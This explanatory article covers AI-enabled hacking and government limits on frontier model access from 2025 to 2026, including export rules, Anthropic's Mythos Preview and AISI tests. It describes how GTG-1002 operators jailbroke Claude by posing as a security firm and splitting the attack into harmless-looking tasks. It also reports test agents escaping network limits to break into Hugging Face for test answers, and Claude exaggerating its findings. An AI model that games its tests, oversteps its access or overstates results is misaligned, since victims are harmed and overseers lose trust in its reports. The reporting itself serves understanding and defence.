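# Government concern over AI-enabled hacking and restrictions on access to frontier AI models, 2025 to 2026

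## How an AI model becomes a hacking risk, and how access to one can be limited

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Such models read and write computer code well enough to find security flaws in other people's software. During 2025 and 2026, governments came to treat that skill as a national security issue, and they issued warnings and set up tests. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

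### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses the vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Someone may know that a program mishandles a certain kind of file without knowing how to use that flaw to take over a machine. When the software's maker learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, a corrected version that users then have to install. Until the patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Afterwards it is an n-day, and attackers can still use it against any machine whose owner has not updated. The definitions of zero-day and n-day follow the glossary in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May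 2025.

An intruder usually begins by learning which programs the target runs and which of them can be reached from the internet. The intruder then finds a vulnerability in one of those programs, or picks a known one that the owner has not patched, and builds or obtains an exploit for it. If the exploit works, the intruder gains a foothold on one machine, which is seldom the one that matters. From there the intruder moves through the network, using passwords, overly broad permissions and further flaws to get into other machines, and finally copies data out or shuts systems down.

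An AI model can help at nearly every stage of a cyberattack. The NCSC judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study victims, research flaws, trick staff into giving access, write simple malware and sort through stolen data. It expected the biggest change in finding flaws and writing exploits. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) treats an attack as a chain of stages and looks for the bottlenecks, which are the stages that take the most time, effort or knowledge. Exploit writing has long needed specialists, so help there changes much more than help with a stage that was already easy.

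The NCSC also thought that a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved, but at least one such attack happened sooner. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get round network restrictions. They then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. The incident shows that such an attack is feasible, but because it was a laboratory evaluation that went wrong, it is little evidence of how often criminals manage one.

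### Why officials feared a general loss of security

AI could lead to more break-ins of the familiar kind, but the larger fear is that a single flaw could expose many organizations at once, because banks, hospitals and ministries run much the same software. Anthropic reported that in February 2026 a Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, more than all reporters together had found in any single month of 2025. It also reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. If an attacker had found these flaws first, those users would have been potential targets.

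A lot of this shared software is old. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in 2026 that decades of "technical debt", meaning unfixed code that is outdated or insecure, had left many hidden flaws. He told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" in which many of those flaws are discovered in quick succession, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Organisations were already struggling to keep up with patching. The telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time for full patching rose from 32 to 43 days in 2025, SecurityWeek reported. Organisations patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under known attack, down from 38%. CPO Magazine pointed out that the data stop in October 2025, so the models of 2026 can't have caused these changes.

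Hacking used to require skill, which limited the number of attackers. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described an intruder who typed vague, low-skill prompts and left Claude to research the exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. The models in that case were already behind the frontier, and Lawfare judged that a freely downloadable model could by then do the same. In a joint warning that June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, cited both lower barriers for attackers and a shrinking time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. The NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between the systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not.

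### A worked example

In an invented example, a file-sharing program runs on 100,000 machines. On day 0, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor releases a patch on day 14. Owners install it at a steady rate, and by day 60 half of the machines have it.

The patch reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. Suppose a skilled attacker needs four weeks to get from that comparison to a working exploit. The exploit is ready on day 42, when about 30,000 machines have the patch and 70,000 do not. Now suppose a model does the same work in six hours and nothing else changes. The exploit is ready the day the patch comes out, when nearly all of the 100,000 machines are still vulnerable. Counting each unpatched machine once for every day a working exploit exists, up to day 60, gives about 1.1 million machine-days of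 exposure to the slow attacker and about 3.4 million to the fast one. To limit the fast attacker to 70,000 targets, owners would have to install 30,000 patches in six hours.

The two weeks before the patch also become less safe. Private reporting works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which used to be likely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with co-authors at the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Rediscovery becomes more likely once many people can use similar models to search the same code. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks of one another, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

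Most vendors take longer than the fourteen days in the example to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from one large disclosure programme, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The example's six hours are plausible. Vendors know that a fix gives attackers hints about the flaw, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect users who are slow to update. But Firefox's code is public, including its fixes. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned public fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to the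 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The four-week figure is the weak point of the example. The security firm Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019. By 2023 the gap was 5 days, so human attackers had removed most of the margin before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Public records also do not yet contain the jump in attack speed that the example would predict. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. But for flaws that attackers went on to use, the median delay between publication and official listing as exploited stayed at 2 to 5 days, as it had since 2022. Defenders may have absorbed the extra load, or attackers may not yet have been using the new tools at scale,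 or may have been using them in ways that the lists miss. Lbath and colleagues say that these explanations cannot be distinguished using the records, so the case for alarm in 2026 rested more on demonstrations than on a measured rise in the speed of attacks.

### Why the same skill serves defenders

Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and a request to find one looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, proving that it is real, patching it and checking the patch. Only patching is mainly defensive. Even so, a busy maintainer wants to see the proof, which may be a working exploit, before spending a day on a report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the NCSC describe further uses, including hardening systems before an attack and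 detecting threats, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

Every restriction therefore limits defenders too. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that human experts cannot simply replace these tools and that defenders will need access to them to meet "the new defensive baseline". On that view, an organisation without access becomes weaker relative to its attackers even if its own systems stay the same.

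The harm from restricting access depends largely on who is shut out. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk, against 58 to 94% where the finder selected the reports or worked inside the owner's process. A British government pilot ran into the same difficulty, and *When AI leaves the lab* describes the need to fit AI into prioritisation, review and patch-writing without overwhelming the people who do that work. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues also found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Outsiders who send long lists of bugs therefore help less than one might expect, and a restriction does most harm when it shuts out the people who own the code and can change it.

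### Where access can be limited

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer. The file for a hosted model stays on machines that belong to the developer or a cloud provider, and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model. Most ways of limiting access depend on the model being hosted.

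The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, unless a government forbids it. Withholding them does not prevent theft, misuse through the hosted service, or a rival's release of a comparable model. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these capabilities "by months only". A delay of a few months is useful if owners patch their systems during it. In the hypothetical case above, it would be long enough to write the fix and install it on half of the machines.

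Developers of hosted models can also train them to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor for abuse. A jailbreak gets a model to do something these safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works in a few cases, perhaps for one kind of question, while a universal one works broadly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that narrow jailbreaks get through every safeguard in the industry and that someone will probably find universal ones in the future. The company's strategy was to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch abuse through monitoring, for which it keeps customer data for 30 days. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside tests don't suggest that it overstated the weakness of safeguards. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from Google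 and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Harmful requests are also hard to filter out when most people who make the same requests have legitimate reasons. Anthropic says the jailbreak behind the June order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws.

Identity checks screen the user rather than the request. Developers and cloud providers can both apply them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits. Someone with a stolen account or a dishonest employee can still get past such a check. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect on misuse, but the effect may not have been measured properly.

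A stricter version gives the model only to trusted partners, organisations that receive early or fuller access, usually to defend their own systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer chooses the partners, though the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process through which the government can help choose them. Partners can leak, and organisations off the list have to wait for the partners' patches. Staged release goes further by opening the model to wider groups step by step, so it limits access only until the last stage. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. In the example, two weeks would be long enough to produce a patch but would leave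 owners no time to install it.

Only a government can impose a rule that limits access by nationality, but the developer has to carry it out. Such a rule does not restrict attackers who are citizens, and it depends on the developer knowing its users' nationalities. In June 2026 Anthropic could comply with a bar on foreign nationals only by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider what controls they needed to establish users' nationality.

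That episode was also a withdrawal, the bluntest way to limit access. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, by choice or under orders, but nobody can withdraw published weights. After a hosted model is switched off, exploits already made with it keep working, and defenders lose the tool on the same day as attackers.

The legal instrument in June 2026 was an export control, which bars an item from going to certain places or people without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for civilian technology that also has military or security uses.

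BIS's *Deemed Exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, although permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt. The rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people can read) but not object code (the form that machines run), as JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* explains. Lawyers can therefore argue over whether a customer who only sends questions to a hosted model receives anything that the rule covers.

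## Warnings and first controls, January 2025 to March 2026

The United States first tried to apply export controls to AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended existing limits on advanced chips and added a control on model weights. Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. But to write it, the bureau had to decide which models to control and what counts as exporting one, and both questions arose again in June 2026.

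### Why BIS chose to control weights

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, had assessed that AI models could support powerful cyber attacks, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and aid foreign militaries and mass surveillance. BIS cited this assessment, but the rule included no test of a model's hacking ability.

BIS chose to control the weights because they are hard to make and easy to copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, but a thief can instantly send the finished file anywhere in the world. Having the file also makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards. BIS reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do.

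### Which models the rule covered

The control, listed as item 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS called the amount of computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose this threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

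The rule includes a method for counting training operations. In a simple network with N weights, passing one training example through it takes about 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D examples therefore takes about 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models train on.

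BIS also tried to close a loophole that would let a developer train one very large model, train a second on its outputs, and claim that the second had needed little computation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

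Even with careful counting, a compute threshold covers large models, which are not necessarily the best at hacking. A smaller model with a lot of extra training on software flaws could stay below the threshold.

### The exemption for open weights

Anyone could still publish a model's weights without a licence, however capable the model was. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Small companies and independent researchers also relied on open models, including for work on defences against cyber attacks. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks. A developer could also build on a published model and keep the result closed without falling under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. (The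 rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

A second exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone could download. In practice, the threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If someone had released an open model as capable as those that normally take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have been controlled.

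*The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these provisions made the control "largely symbolic". That is too harsh, though the control was certainly narrow. It could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, which AISI later estimated at a few months in cyber skills. Dropping the exemption for weaker closed models would have achieved little, because the stronger open model would still have been free to download. A ban on publishing could have protected more, but it would have sacrificed the research and business that BIS wanted to keep.

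### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would refuse by default if the recipient was headquartered outside a list of favoured places. The list consisted of the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not on it.

A company based in a listed place could receive weights without a licence, even at a site elsewhere, if it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

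The control also covered models trained abroad. BIS reasoned that training a model of this size required advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It therefore claimed authority over weights produced with those chips in any country. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model in India on such chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil.

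The rule was much looser for staff than the June 2026 order, which applied according to a person's nationality. BIS waived the new licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in listed places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI company could therefore have kept working with its weights.

If a firm based outside the listed places rented machines from an American cloud company to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company had to ask whether the firm planned to export the model's weights. If the firm did, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the firm to get one.

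The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. It wanted foreign customers to keep their access to even the most capable American models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests to a model. The rule was a defence against theft and careless storage of models abroad, and it would not have stopped a foreign hacker from using a model through an ordinary customer account.

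### The withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal step, which is needed to take an unenforced rule off the books, was listed in the government's regulatory agenda as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", as the Federal Register's entry for the rule shows (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

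Lawyers had expected the policy to last longer. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a January note to clients, predicted that the concerns behind the rule "will continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". That prediction looked wrong in May 2025 but more accurate in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that customers reached over the internet, a kind of access the Biden rule had deliberately left unrestricted.

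### Britain's forecast to 2027

On 7 May 2025, six days before the American withdrawal, Britain's NCSC published its assessment of AI and the cyber threat. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, launched it at the agency's CYBERUK conference, according to Security on Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. The assessment updated the NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years and worsen ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

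The assessment is intelligence analysis and does not rely on experiments or a statistical model. The NCSC combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, so outsiders cannot check all of the evidence. The assessment covers only computer break-ins, not other uses of AI such as online propaganda. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

Its probability words come from a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which each phrase stands for a range of percentages. Gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring phrases distinct. The main judgements fall on the scale as follows.

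| Phrase | Approximate range | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes parts of a break-in more effective and shortens the time from disclosure of a flaw to its use; a divide opens between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools give more states and criminals the means to break in; skilled attackers get better at finding and using zero-days |
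| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open models make it easier to build similar models and specialised tools |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

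In the NCSC's forecast, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in three. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was therefore something the NCSC had thought less likely than not, and one such event is weak evidence about whether the forecast was badly made.

The predicted divide follows from the first and last rows, because attackers would get faster but only some defenders would get AI tools. The NCSC was particularly worried about the suppliers of critical infrastructure and the computers that run industrial equipment. Its forecast is hard to check because it did not define "keeping pace" or say how large the "large proportion" would be. It also did not estimate how fast the models were improving, which AISI later tried to do.

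In the same assessment, the NCSC thought that only highly capable states, with money, good training data and experts, could get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open models. Skilled criminals would look for ways around the safeguards on those models and sell the result as a service to less skilled criminals.

The NCSC told organisations to improve their basic security and to take care when connecting AI to their own systems, because an attacker might use the AI as a way in. It did not propose limits on who could use a model. Earlier that year, Britain had also issued an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the NCSC had produced with the technology ministry. The government wanted the code to become the basis of a global standard.

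### Anthropic's ownership rule

With the Diffusion Rule gone, American developers largely decided which foreign customers could use their hosted models. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries. On 5 September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies anywhere that were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A Chinese firm's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy access.

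Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also feared that they would use Claude to help the Chinese military or to train competing models. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

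Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the ownership rule covered ordinary use over the internet. But it was a term of service, and it worked best on companies that signed contracts in their own names, since spies can open accounts under false names.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Later that month Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. In November Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

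The human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, and connected it to common security programs, many of them free. To get past the safeguards, they told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

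Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws and wrote exploits for them. When a break-in worked, it collected passwords, used them to reach other machines and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. It also kept records so the operators could resume the work later. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take.

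Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities.

Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic had claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do so much of what they wanted when the same models often frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses that let other organisations check whether the same group has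 attacked them.

The percentage is also less informative than it sounds, because a machine can account for most of the work by running thousands of routine scans while a person makes the few choices that matter. Picking the targets and building the system around Claude took human skill that the figure may not capture.

A day after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic had already acknowledged in the original report that Claude exaggerated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It said it kept building such models because defenders need the same abilities, and added that its own investigators had used Claude heavily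 to analyse the evidence.

Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 80 to 90% figure, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that it could catch abuse. The more modest claim, that a coding agent carried out several stages of real break-ins under human direction, is much easier to believe, especially after the events of July 2026. It also fits the NCSC's forecast that skilled people would stay involved while automating parts of the attack. The case fits less well with the NCSC's picture of states drawing on their own resources. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, a state-backed team was relying on a commercial American product that Anthropic could switch off.

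### OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk

OpenAI addressed the problem through its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A model is "High" in cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, which it could do by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in this category at launch.

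OpenAI did so as a precaution, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition but could not rule it out. The model was therefore treated as meeting the definition unless shown otherwise, although OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged the evidence. The Diffusion Rule had used the size of a training run as a proxy for danger, whereas OpenAI considered directly what the model could do to a defended network.

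Despite the label, paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex from the first day, with API access to follow. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitored its use for signs of attack. It could send requests flagged as risky to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, and warned that this would sometimes happen to people doing legitimate security work.

For those people, OpenAI set up a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who verified their identity could use the model for security work with fewer interruptions. Companies could request access for their whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a smaller, invitation-only group. Even verified users could not use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to help defenders pay for its models.

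Verification also makes an abuser easier to trace. It would have hindered GTG-1002, whose operators only had to claim that they worked for a security firm. However, a spy service can forge documents or recruit someone with real ones.

In March 2026 OpenAI extended the High safeguards to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. It still released the model widely, and people who did no security work would rarely have noticed the controls.

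## Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm it caused, April and May 2026

Anthropic was more cautious with its next model than OpenAI had been. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Selected organisations would get it first, so that they could repair their software before other developers had equally capable models. Part of the news had already leaked in March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

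### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the software's maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

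*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. If it found something, it wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

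The OpenBSD flaw shows what kind of mistake the model could catch. When an OpenBSD machine sends data, it keeps a list of gaps, the stretches that the other side has not yet confirmed receiving. The machine checked that the end of each newly confirmed stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion away from the real ones. This made the machine's arithmetic overflow, and it treated the same number as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted gap, and crashed. The missing check was usually harmless by itself, which may be why human reviewers overlooked it.

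Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and join these into complete attacks. In one test, researchers gave the model flaws from the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers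 with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Anthropic said it had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any developer that builds a better coding model may also build a better hacking tool, even without meaning to.

### How much outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept their details secret. Anyone could inspect the patched examples, and those flaws were real, but Anthropic had picked them, so they are weak evidence about the thousands it did not describe. The published examples also varied in importance. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the model failed to build a working exploit for another flaw they described in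 software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

Anthropic hired outside security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic estimated that, if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. The reviewers' agreement is decent evidence that the model wasn't producing large numbers of false alarms. It is weaker evidence for the estimated total, because Anthropic paid the reviewers and sent them the bugs it considered most severe rather than a random sample.

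For some undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document about the flaw. Any change to the document produces a different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner, and it acknowledged that some of its claims were hard to verify in the meantime.

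### Project Glasswing and its partners

Anthropic named its partner programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access.

Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on, because one fix can protect millions of users. This choice fits the evidence that reported flaws are fixed more often when the finder works with the code's owner. All eleven launch partners were American, and only one was a bank. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

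The partners could scan their own code and the open-source code they used, examine compiled programs without the source code, and try to break into their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

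By 2 June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing the flaws was likely to be slower than finding them, since by April maintainers had patched so few of those Anthropic itself had found.

Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, for Bloomberg, that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction on access. They cite a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg had seen.

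### What the British government's tests found

The best independent evidence came from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use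 up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported in May that it had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts per model are too few to conclude much from that difference. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

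An attacker who succeeds three times in ten can improve the odds by trying again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

AISI's test networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often use. The model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack, so the test did not cover breaking in. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks without human help, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. It planned new tests with monitoring and automatic responses to intrusions.

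### Measuring the speed of progress

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI also tried to measure how quickly these skills were improving. It defined the length of each task in a set of short hacking exercises as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then ran the models on every task and calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI calls this length the model's 80%-reliability time horizon.

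Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expected it to succeed in four out of five attempts at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in AISI's set. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. It is only a rough guide to any single task, because some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, and vice versa.

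In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The time horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length in a year at the earlier rate, and to about 5.9 times at the later one.

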